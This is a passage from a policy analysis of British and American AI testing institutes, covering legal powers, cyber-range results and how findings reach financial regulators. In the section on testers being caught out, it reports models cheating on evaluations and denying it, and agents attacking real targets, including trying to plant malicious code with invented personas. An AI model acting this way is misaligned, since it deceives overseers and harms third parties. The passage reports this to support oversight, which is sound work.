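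Self-assessment has some value because a developer has every level of access to its own model, as much time as it wants, and records of real use that no outsider can obtain. But the developer also has a product to sell. The usual reason to give outsiders access is to check the developer's account, and very little of the law in these twenty jurisdictions gives them the means to do so.

Schwab and colleagues identified eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The others, including the institutes in Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore, can measure a danger and report it, but they cannot make a developer that disagrees change its model.

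The results are starker for sector regulators. Twenty-five of the documents govern a single sector, such as finance, health or elections, and only four of their 97 provisions take the model itself as the thing to evaluate. Three of these are in Singaporean health guidance and one comes from the UK's competition authority, and none is enforceable. The enforceable sector rules apply to systems already running inside a supervised organisation. In the earlier example, the medical regulator could require the hospital to check its summaries, but it would have no way to get access to the underlying model.

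Sector rules can still be strong within their own sectors. Fifteen of the 21 financial provisions count as enforceable even though all of them are in guidance. Schwab and colleagues' explanation is that a bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect questions at their next meeting. An American developer without a banking licence does not have these meetings.

Japan has partly worked around the problem by using its purchasing power. A 2026 guideline requires companies that sell generative AI to the government to undergo conformity checks and testing, and to repeat them after a major model update. The guideline has no statutory force and applies only to companies that want to sell to the government.

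These counts are based on texts, so they are weak evidence of what happens in practice. A body may have influence without formal powers, or have powers but no staff to use them. The researchers chose the sample deliberately, so the proportions do not generalise to the rest of the world. They built part of their framework from the EU AI Act, so comparisons favour the EU. They also left out defence and national security, which may well include some of the arrangements for testing hacking ability.

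### The British argument about compulsion

*Guardrails for growth*, which the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, makes the most detailed recent case for legal powers. It identifies ten gaps in British AI safety law, including the lack of a statutory power to obtain models. Other gaps include the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, the lack of evidence that a model is safe before release, and the lack of any power to restrict or halt its use.

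The MPs on the committee admire AISI and attribute much of its success to voluntary cooperation, which they want to protect. But they object that voluntary cooperation guarantees very little. A company can withhold a new model, fail to disclose an incident, or rely on its own assessment when AISI's is less favourable. They want the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable.

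The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, also favours compulsion. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a peer quoted the institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists pre-market evaluation and testing by regulators among the problems with existing protections.

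Ministers fear that AISI would lose the access it already has if companies were legally required to provide it. The companies are foreign and have been generous by the standards of most industries. A company that faces a legal demand may hand over the minimum and have its lawyers attend every meeting, and it might also delay a British launch. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as delicately balancing efforts to keep Britain in touch with the leading AI powers against growing calls for regulation.

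Britain's loss of access in September doesn't settle much about compulsion, because it began with a request from the White House rather than a developer changing its mind. Supporters of compulsion can point out that Britain lost access even though it had passed no law, and ministers can answer that it regained access without one. Under a British statute, Anthropic would have had to weigh a legal duty in London against a request from Washington, and it isn't obvious which it would have followed. The statute would at least have attached consequences to refusal. It would probably have achieved nothing against an American export-control order, since a company can hardly break American law to satisfy a British regulator.

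The committee acknowledges part of this problem, noting that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. The obvious sanction is to bar untested models from the British market. This would hurt a company with many British customers, but the government would hesitate to do it because British hospitals and banks would lose the product too. A ban also wouldn't stop a company from using a model internally, or stop anyone from downloading published weights from abroad.

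A separate argument concerns who should hold any new powers. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, sees many merits in relying on existing regulators. But it says many of them lack resources, powers and technical expertise, and that the most advanced models may need a more centralised approach. That could mean turning AISI into a regulator, or leaving it as a tester and giving the powers to another body.

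One reason to keep testing separate from enforcement is that testers learn a lot by talking to developers' staff. An engineer may tell a visiting researcher which safeguard is weakest, but is less likely to tell someone who can fine the company. A regulator also has to follow formal procedures and defend its decisions in court, which would slow a research team down. People who join government to study models may not want to spend their time preparing cases.

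Those who want a regulator can fairly reply that if AISI passes its findings to a separate enforcer, the company will know, and its engineers may become just as guarded. If AISI does not pass them on, the enforcer has to repeat the tests or act without the findings. Separation might still help if the law specified which findings AISI must pass on, perhaps only those above a stated level of danger, and kept the rest of the conversation confidential.

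Parliament could also compel access without creating a regulator, by requiring developers to submit models to AISI but giving nobody the power to block a release. AISI could then examine models that companies would prefer not to show it, while remaining a research body. This would not satisfy the committee, which also wants someone to be able to stop a dangerous release, but it would avoid many of the objections to making AISI an enforcer.

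The government has moved back and forth on this. Radmore reported in *Government responds on governance of AI* that it had promised to put the institute on a statutory footing and to consult on legislation for the most powerful models, but Schwab's team found that AISI still had no statutory mandate in the summer of 2026. In October 2025, Baroness Lloyd was asked whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions. Answering for the government, she stressed its research and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Westminster Brief recorded that in May 2026 a minister also pointed to new powers over unregulated chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act. Those powers cover products and do not obviously help anyone obtain an unreleased model.

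The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was less definite in a letter to the committee's chair on 23 September 2026, the day before the Politico story. Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### Can a dependent tester be frank?

A tester that needs a company's permission to examine its models has a reason to be lenient. Suppose AISI finds something embarrassing and thinks there is a 5% chance that publishing it will lose the institute access to that company's next ten models. The expected loss is access to half a model (0.05 × 10), which is small compared with the benefit of warning the public about a serious danger. For a minor fault, the institute might reasonably decide to keep quiet. But someone has to judge whether each fault is minor or serious, and that person will also make the next request for access.

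The tester could soften its findings without saying anything false, for example by choosing a milder adjective, publishing after the launch instead of before it, or reporting an average across several unnamed models. A reader outside the institute would struggle to detect any of these.

Nobody appears to have produced evidence that AISI has softened a finding. It also faces pressure not to, because its researchers have reputations to protect and a developer gains little from the approval of a laboratory that approves everything. Still, the lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because any evidence would mostly be in private drafts and emails.

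A legal right of access would remove this pressure, but a public tester also depends on its own government. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to report informally to a White House office. The center, apparently CAISI under a new name, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. If the administration wanted a model released quickly, or wanted to punish its developer, it could press such a tester to soften or exaggerate a finding.

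Scrutiny by a legislature can help if legislators can meet the testers. On 7 September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. Access agreements could bring some of the same benefits if they settled, before testing began, what the institute would publish and when. The developer could ask the institute to correct factual errors and remove details that would help an attacker, but it would have no say over the conclusions.

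## What the UK and US institutes test

The specialists at AISI and CAISI, whom few sector regulators could hire, mainly look for threats to national security. Their results matter to banks, hospitals and phone companies, which all have networks to defend. But the regulators of these sectors have many questions about AI that neither institute tries to answer.

### Staff, money and recruitment

According to its own figures from mid-2026, AISI has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million. It also has priority access to a national public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. Its annual budget is nearly five times the £14 million that the invented hub in the earlier example spent on shared testing, but AISI also does work that the hub does not, including long research projects and more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers.

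AISI's technical team has more than tripled since May 2024, when it had just over 30 researchers. The institute describes itself as a start-up inside government and hires from AI companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist also came from a leading AI laboratory. In 2024 the institute opened an office in San Francisco, close to many of the people it wanted to recruit.

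AISI pays technical specialists an allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that its salaries are still lower than the private sector's, but they think it has been good at attracting talent. AISI probably attracts specialists partly because it can offer early access to new models and a great deal of computing power, which a medicines regulator offering the same salary could not.

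Official figures for CAISI are scarcer. A British government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), described AISI's testing team as the biggest in any government-backed AI body, which would make CAISI's smaller. The release was promoting AISI's work, so it is weak evidence.

### What the institutes look for

AISI's testing and research fall into a few broad areas.

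| Area | What the testers want to know | An example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Can a model break into software and networks? | Attacks on simulated company networks |
| Chemistry and biology | Could a model help someone cause serious harm with these sciences? | Whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information |
| Safeguards | How easily can a user get round a model's refusals? | An automated way of defeating the best-defended systems |
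| Autonomy and control | Would an agent escape its test environment or evade its operators? | A benchmark of escapes from a sealed test environment |
| Influence on people | Does a model persuade, flatter or mislead its users? | Whether AI systems admit to being AI, in five languages |

Neither institute routinely tests whether a model treats loan applicants of different races alike, whether it can summarise a patient's notes accurately, or whether a phone company's help line misleads customers about their bills. AISI comes closest to consumer protection in its work on influence. It has studied whether chatbots misinform voters and whether a question's wording makes a model more likely to flatter the person asking. But these studies cover models and people in general, so a telecom regulator could not use them to judge a particular help line.

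CAISI's published evaluations are partly comparisons between American and Chinese AI. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, it measured hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. It called the model the most capable from China at the time, but behind the leading American models. A high mathematics score helps the US government judge how far ahead its own industry is, but it isn't a danger in itself and is of little use to a bank supervisor.

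### The new names of 2025

In February 2025 the UK government replaced "safety" with "security" in AISI's name and said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, making it CAISI, and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and to assess foreign as well as American AI systems.

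In Britain the change affected the institute's existing tests less than those it might have added later. AISI's first technical results, in May 2024, already covered hacking, chemistry, biology, the abilities of agents, and safeguards. A body for AI safety could have added tests for discrimination as it grew, and sector regulators could have asked it to. Since February 2025 they have had little reason to expect such tests, so a regulator worried about biased lending must rely on the bank's tests or find its own testers.

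Neither institute became a regulator when it was renamed. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers and wanted to contribute its expertise to standards written with the industry.

### Twelve attacks on an invented company

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported a result from Zero Energy, a cyber range, or simulated network for a model to attack. The designers of AISI's earlier ranges had left a weak route for the model to find, but Zero Energy had no such route. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design. The work took five months.

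The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate Windows directories, which control accounts and permissions for the corporate, management and research computers. Administrators have a dedicated machine for their most sensitive work, and protective software runs on the network's computers.

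Each run began on a machine that had hacking tools and a connection to the network but no login details. The model had to gain administrative control of the research computers and prove it by recovering an encoded administrator password. AISI gave it this goal but no advice on how to reach it. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, and the models had no internet access.

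AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A fault in the computing infrastructure cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Some news coverage led with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the median is a better guide to what an attack would usually take. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI thought GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed the task, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

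According to AISI, the two Astra models carried out original security research. They formed hypotheses about how the network's defences worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. It also said the results supported OpenAI's decision to place both models in its highest category of cyber risk.

The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which is unlikely to be luck. If its true success rate on this network were 78%, it would have about a 5% chance of succeeding every time, so the usual 95% standard rules out anything much lower. All twelve runs were on the Zero Energy network, so they give no comparable figure for how many other companies' networks the model could break into.

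GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs of the test would have cost about $2,000 in computing in total at the median price. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November. AISI needed only four days because it had already spent five months preparing the range. A sector regulator could easily afford the tokens, but it would struggle to find the people to build such a range.

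### From the test network to a real one

AISI misconfigured the network's router, which let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the company. The model could reach protected internal services from its starting machine without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. AISI therefore treated the runs as if an intruder had already gained a foothold. In the next version of the range, it plans to test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold separately.

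Protective software was running, but no human defenders watched for alarms or tried to shut the models out. In a real bank, a security team might notice strange activity within an hour and disconnect the affected machines. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects login details, because it did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

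Other differences from real networks could make an attack easier or harder. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, so an attacker has fewer possible ways in. It also has no employees to trick and none of the forgotten old computers that many hospitals still run. A real attacker could spend more than AISI did or have a human expert steer the model, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help such a person.

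Another tester's result also calls for some caution. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the AI security company Irregular found in September that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This may be compatible with AISI's finding, since the two used different targets and the router error made Zero Energy less hardened than its designers intended. GPT-6 Astra also scored only 52% in Irregular's tests of evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Zero Energy could not measure the model's ability to avoid detection because nobody was watching.

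GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved the range every time they completed a run, but the newer model's speed would leave a human security team far less time to react. Suppose, for illustration, that the team has a 10% chance of noticing an intruder in each hour of an attack. An attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would escape notice about 1% of the time. An attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would escape notice about 20% of the time, and one as short as its fastest run would do so 57% of the time.

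The test is good evidence that a model without safeguards can take over a small, well-designed network when it starts with a foothold and nobody is monitoring the network. This is worrying because many organisations have worse networks and no one monitoring them at night. It doesn't show that a customer could do the same to a bank with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released with tighter safeguards. OpenAI also requires extra vetting for people who want more help with security work. NCSC nonetheless argued in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the pace of progress had changed the risks for every organisation.

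### A joint assessment of Kimi K3

Zero Energy was AISI's own test. A few months earlier, AISI and CAISI had jointly assessed Kimi K3, a later model from Moonshot. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published a preliminary assessment on 23 July, only a week after the release (CAISI, 2026).

They used two main tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far it can get towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The leading American models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

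The other test was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It is easier than Zero Energy because it has weak defences and an intended route. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the most successful American models had completed it in six and seven.

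These success rates are very uncertain because each is based on only ten attempts. One success in ten is consistent, at the 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate were 10%, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts can also be cheap. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives AISI's costs for a test of this kind with a budget of 100 million tokens: about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also Chinese.

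Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and the institutes had tested the American models with their safeguards off. The comparison therefore measured what the models could do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. Because the public versions of the American models have safeguards on, a test of what customers could get would probably have put Kimi K3 closer to them, or even ahead.

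The assessment does not list which institute ran each test. AISI seems to have supplied the simulated network, since The Last Ones belongs to it. CAISI seems to have supplied much of the statistical comparison, since the charts are credited to CAISI and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also attributes the analysis of American and Chinese progress over time to it. The institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and to share research, access and staff, and later that year they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

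Even working together, the institutes could run only some of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and CAISI's estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rested on ExploitBench alone. The estimates for other models drew on more tasks and were more precise. AISI planned to run its usual tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public.

### When the testers were caught out

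AISI has been unusually open about problems in its own testing, and its accounts are useful to any regulator considering the same work. In July 2026 it published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which defined cheating as taking a shortcut outside the task or against its rules. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the computer they were running on or probed the testing software for the answer.

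All five models in the study sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which suggests that a developer's training methods have a large influence on cheating. AISI regards its figures as minimums because the AI monitor it used to find cheating can miss cases.

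When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI could not check this for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to their reasoning. The institute therefore reads transcripts by hand before publishing its results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results. However, its reviewers could have failed to recognise some cheating.

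A more serious problem came to light a week later, on 28 July, when AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had been comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of nineteen unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

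Anthropic's Mythos 5 took seventeen of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures don't measure how often each model misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. One agent had left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, and most of the actions came from a single line of activity.

AISI accepted part of the blame. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, but had not told them what they were forbidden to do there. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it appear that the agent could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. Some agents with correct instructions also misbehaved. AISI had no system for monitoring this evaluation in real time. It stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days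 earlier.

After the incident, AISI also began checking that each task can be solved by the intended route and auditing old evaluations for similar behaviour. It planned a review by METR, an independent evaluator. The models that attacked Zero Energy in November had no internet access, which made the test safer but somewhat less realistic. AISI had meanwhile built a simulated test for attacks on software projects. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models.

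Set-up errors affected three pieces of AISI's published work in 2026: an impossible task in the cheating study, the wrong instructions in July, and the router in Zero Energy. An organisation that publishes its mistakes will look worse than one that doesn't, so these errors don't make AISI a careless tester. They suggest that these tests are hard to set up correctly, even with over a hundred technical staff. A small team at a telecom regulator should expect to make similar mistakes and might take longer to notice them.

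The pace of progress has surprised AISI as well. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. AISI had also expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for much longer than it did.

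### What a sector regulator could conclude

The regulator of the bank in the opening example could use Zero Energy to decide what to ask about the bank's defences. It could ask whether someone watches the network at night, whether the bank has tested what happens once an intruder is inside, and how quickly staff could cut off part of the network. If the answer to the last question is the next working day, the bank has a problem, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack took less than 16 hours. The regulator already has authority over the bank, and it doesn't need the exact probability of an attack to ask these questions.

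A bank supervisor could also use AISI's results to estimate how soon such abilities might become freely available. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a model about as capable at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra could become available for anyone to download sometime between March and June 2027. This is a rough forecast, since the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025 and could narrow again. Still, it gives the supervisor a reason to set a deadline for improvements in months rather than years.

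The same supervisor could not conclude that the bank should stop using GPT-6.2 Astra to answer customers who are behind on their loans. The danger shown by the test comes mainly from attackers who have such a model, and they can attack the bank whichever product it buys. The supervisor also could not recommend a safer supplier, because AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. The hacking score also does not measure whether the loan assistant treats borrowers fairly.

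If the phone company lets an agent change customers' contracts, its regulator could reasonably ask for a separate record of what the agent did, since AISI's work on cheating found that models do not reliably report their own misconduct. The regulator could also ask whether the agent has more access than it needs. GPT-5.4 broke the rules 14.1% of the time in hacking tests, but the rate on the help line could be different. To estimate that rate, the company would have to test its own agent on its own customers' requests.

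The institutes' results would help the medical regulator least. Zero Energy gives the regulator good reason to ask about the hospital's network, which may well be older and less closely watched than the bank's, but the results are almost irrelevant to the summaries of patients' notes.

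## How test results reach sector regulators

AISI published its Zero Energy results, but it doesn't publish everything it finds. A sector regulator can learn from a technical body in at least six ways.

| Channel | What it carries | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Published report | Scores, the set-up, the main caveats | Attack details, commercial secrets, some results for unreleased models |
| Confidential briefing | Some of those details, and answers to questions | Anything the listeners lack clearance to hear |
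| Secondment | A feel for how far to trust a result | Much of its value when the person goes home |
| Joint test team | The regulator's own questions, built into the test | Breadth, because a team can study only a few questions |
| Shared software | A way to run and record tests | The hub's secret tasks and special access to models |
| Guidance from another technical body | Instructions that firms can follow | Most of the uncertainty in the evidence |

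Published reports reach the most people, including regulators in countries with no institute. Confidential briefings carry more detail but can be awkward to act on. A supervisor who learns in confidence that a model can break a certain payments program can't easily tell fifty banks to replace the program without revealing the flaw.

Secrecy also hinders the hub. Bank supervisors know which banks are slow to fix their software but keep this information confidential. Unless they share it privately, AISI has to design its simulated networks without knowing what a weak bank's network looks like.

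Secondments and joint teams would do most to help a regulator whose questions differ from the hub's. For example, an AISI engineer could spend six months helping the medical regulator build a test of patient summaries. There is little public sign of either arrangement in finance. The governor of the Bank of England mentioned neither when he described the Bank's work on AI to MPs in July (Bailey, 2026).

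AISI has offered its testing software, Inspect, for free since May 2024. A bank supervisor could use Inspect to put 200 questions from imaginary borrowers to a bank's loan assistant, mark the answers and keep a record. The bank could then run the same test and compare results. But the supervisor would still have to write the questions, and Inspect doesn't come with a version of the model with its safeguards off.

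For hacking, AISI measures what models can do, and NCSC, Britain's cyber defence authority, turns the findings into advice on how organisations can protect themselves. The medical regulator has no equivalent of NCSC to tell hospitals how to check an AI-generated summary, so it would have to work that out itself.

### Mythos and the banks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to selected organisations because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. By 12 April, officials from the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) were in urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to Reuters (2026). Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported the next day that the model would be on the agenda of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group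 (CMORG). The Bank and the trade body UK Finance jointly chair this group of financial firms and authorities.

AISI published its own results the same month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos solved 73% of expert-level puzzles in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model had solved any of these before April 2025. Mythos also became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack that AISI later used to test Kimi K3, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the office part of the network.

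AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because its test ranges had no human defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. A bank supervisor would therefore have learned more about the risk to the sector's most weakly defended firms and their smaller suppliers than about the risk to the largest banks.

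Ministers passed on a much shorter version of the test results. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* quoted the AI minister calling Mythos the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber". That statement is useful for getting a chief executive's attention, but it doesn't help a bank's engineers decide what to repair first.

CMORG met on 22 April. James reported in *UK financial sector prepared for Mythos and others, says BoE co-chaired group* that its chairs said afterwards the industry was prepared for Mythos and similar models. They also encouraged firms to use AI in their defences and explore automating their responses. CMORG met again in May, with AISI and NCSC attending.

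AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The Cooling Tower result was more striking because no model had completed that range before.

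AISI published those results on 13 May, and two days later the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement to financial firms. MLex's *UK financial services firms warned of frontier AI cyber risks* (2026) linked the warning to British tests of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The statement, which the FCA published on its website, tells firms to make sure their boards understand the risk and to patch software faster and in larger batches. Firms should also keep track of the outside software they use, including open-source programs, control access to their networks, and be able to recover quickly from an attack. It directs them to CMORG and NCSC for further help but does not name AISI.

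The authorities said they were not introducing new expectations, and a careful bank would have recognised most of this advice. AISI's tests probably did more to make the advice urgent than to change its content.

According to the statement, current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve in hacking, and work faster and more cheaply, but it omits AISI's reservation about well-defended networks. The authorities may have had stronger evidence that they did not publish, and a heavily qualified warning is easy to ignore. But a bank that read only the statement could not tell how much of it rested on tests of small, undefended networks. Bailey restored the reservation in his July letter.

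Anthropic's briefing to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial rules for the G20 countries, came too late to influence the statement. On 18 May, Palyekar and Parashuraman, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic was set to brief FSB members on weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system. Bailey, who also chairs the FSB, had asked for the briefing, and its date was not public. British banks had already received a separate briefing on Mythos in April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*.

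### What the Bank learned from whom

Bailey's letter of 9 July to the Commons Treasury Committee helps distinguish some of the Bank's sources. The Bank had independent measurements from AISI. Bailey cited AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 to support the point that Mythos was no longer the only model of its kind. That evaluation is public, so a supervisor in any country could have cited it. He added that the Bank could draw on AISI's guidance and expertise, but did not say what this had included.

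The Bank learned about the scale of the problem and the likely pace of progress from the developers. Bailey repeated Anthropic's figure of 23,019 possible vulnerabilities that Mythos had identified in open-source software by 22 May. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), taken on 14 July, he said he had talked to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and that the model's advances had surprised the company. He also said that models learn to cheat and lie, and that the Bank knew this from the firms developing them. AISI, a government institute, published its own study of cheating about a week later, so on that subject, at least, the governor was still relying publicly on the developers when AISI had nearly finished its measurements.

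Anthropic benefits if banks believe that its model is powerful and that they need it to defend themselves. AISI's results let the Bank check whether part of this was true.

The Bank of England itself worked out what the models could mean for finance. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) lists three things that would determine the danger: how fast the models improve, how soon criminals get them, and how quickly firms strengthen their defences. The committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, used these factors to compare three scenarios.

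It also identified a danger that exists even without an attacker. If AI finds many more software flaws, banks will have to install many more fixes, and any fix can go wrong. For example, a bank that makes 200 software changes a month, each with a 0.5% chance of causing an outage, should expect one outage a month. With 1,000 changes at the same error rate, it should expect five, and more if its engineers rush. AISI's hacking tests can't measure this risk. Measuring it requires someone who knows how banks change their systems and how many other firms depend on them.

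In April, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was also testing whether AI systems might "herd", worsening a market fall by selling at the same time. A laboratory that tests one model at a time would be unlikely to notice this problem.

An MP asked at the July hearing whether the Bank had the staff and know-how to hold its technology suppliers to account. Nathanaël Benjamin, one of its executive directors, replied that the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, had entire divisions of specialists in operational resilience. These specialists can judge whether a bank would recover from an attack, but they may not be able to evaluate a model. They mostly did not need to do so in the Mythos case.

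### Supervisors and banks without access

AISI tested Mythos in April, but on 29 May British banks were still waiting to use it to search their own systems. Reuters reported that Bailey said Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, but that the matter seemed to have got caught up in a process with the US administration. AISI's access had informed British officials about the threat, but it had not given the banks the best available tool for dealing with it.

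Other countries improvised. According to The Next Web, some 40 to 50 organisations had early access to the model, including JPMorgan and several large technology companies. The Federal Reserve and the US Treasury called in the heads of major American banks. Australia's securities regulator began watching the issue in early May, euro-area finance ministers asked for access, and Japan's largest banks obtained the model. Supervisors who had been left out pressed for their own access or for an arrangement through a regulator.

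A supervisor in a country without an institute could read AISI's report the day it came out, so it was almost as well informed about the published results as the Bank. But it had no colleagues in its own government who had run the tests and could answer questions about them. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said many countries were keen to learn from AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

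None of this solved the problem of unequal protection. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) noted that regulators outside the US were worried about it and that the International Monetary Fund had called for closer cooperation. A briefing from Anthropic might be the most detailed account available to supervisors with no tester to ask.

### The test that banks asked for

The Mythos evaluation reached the financial authorities fairly well because hacking was already a shared concern. Harriet Rees, chief information officer at Starling Bank and the UK government's AI "champion" for financial services, had more difficulty with her proposal for standard, independent tests of the general-purpose models that banks use. FStech's *UK weighs standardised testing regime for bank AI models* reported that Rees had submitted the idea to the science department, AISI's parent.

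The PRA had told banks at meetings in October 2025 that they were not monitoring their AI models often enough. According to AI Directory, Rees argued that independent testing would reduce duplicated work and give some assurance that the American models British banks rely on meet a minimum standard. Banks want to know many of the same things about a model, unlike the three buyers in the opening example. They might share a test of whether a model quotes interest rates correctly, or whether it answers a borrower differently when only the borrower's name changes.

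A government spokesperson responded that AISI was focused on security research. When a peer asked the Treasury about independent testing of these models, Livermore (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the government on 1 June by pointing to firms' existing duty to manage the risks of their technology. That leaves the testing to each bank. In this case the hub can share results with the regulator but has none to share.

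### Bailey's case for testing first

By the summer, Bailey wanted more international testing. In his *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (Bailey, 2026), published on 23 July, he said the Bank had called for countries to coordinate their tests of frontier models before wider deployment. On 31 August he wrote to the G20 that the risks would not respect national borders (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

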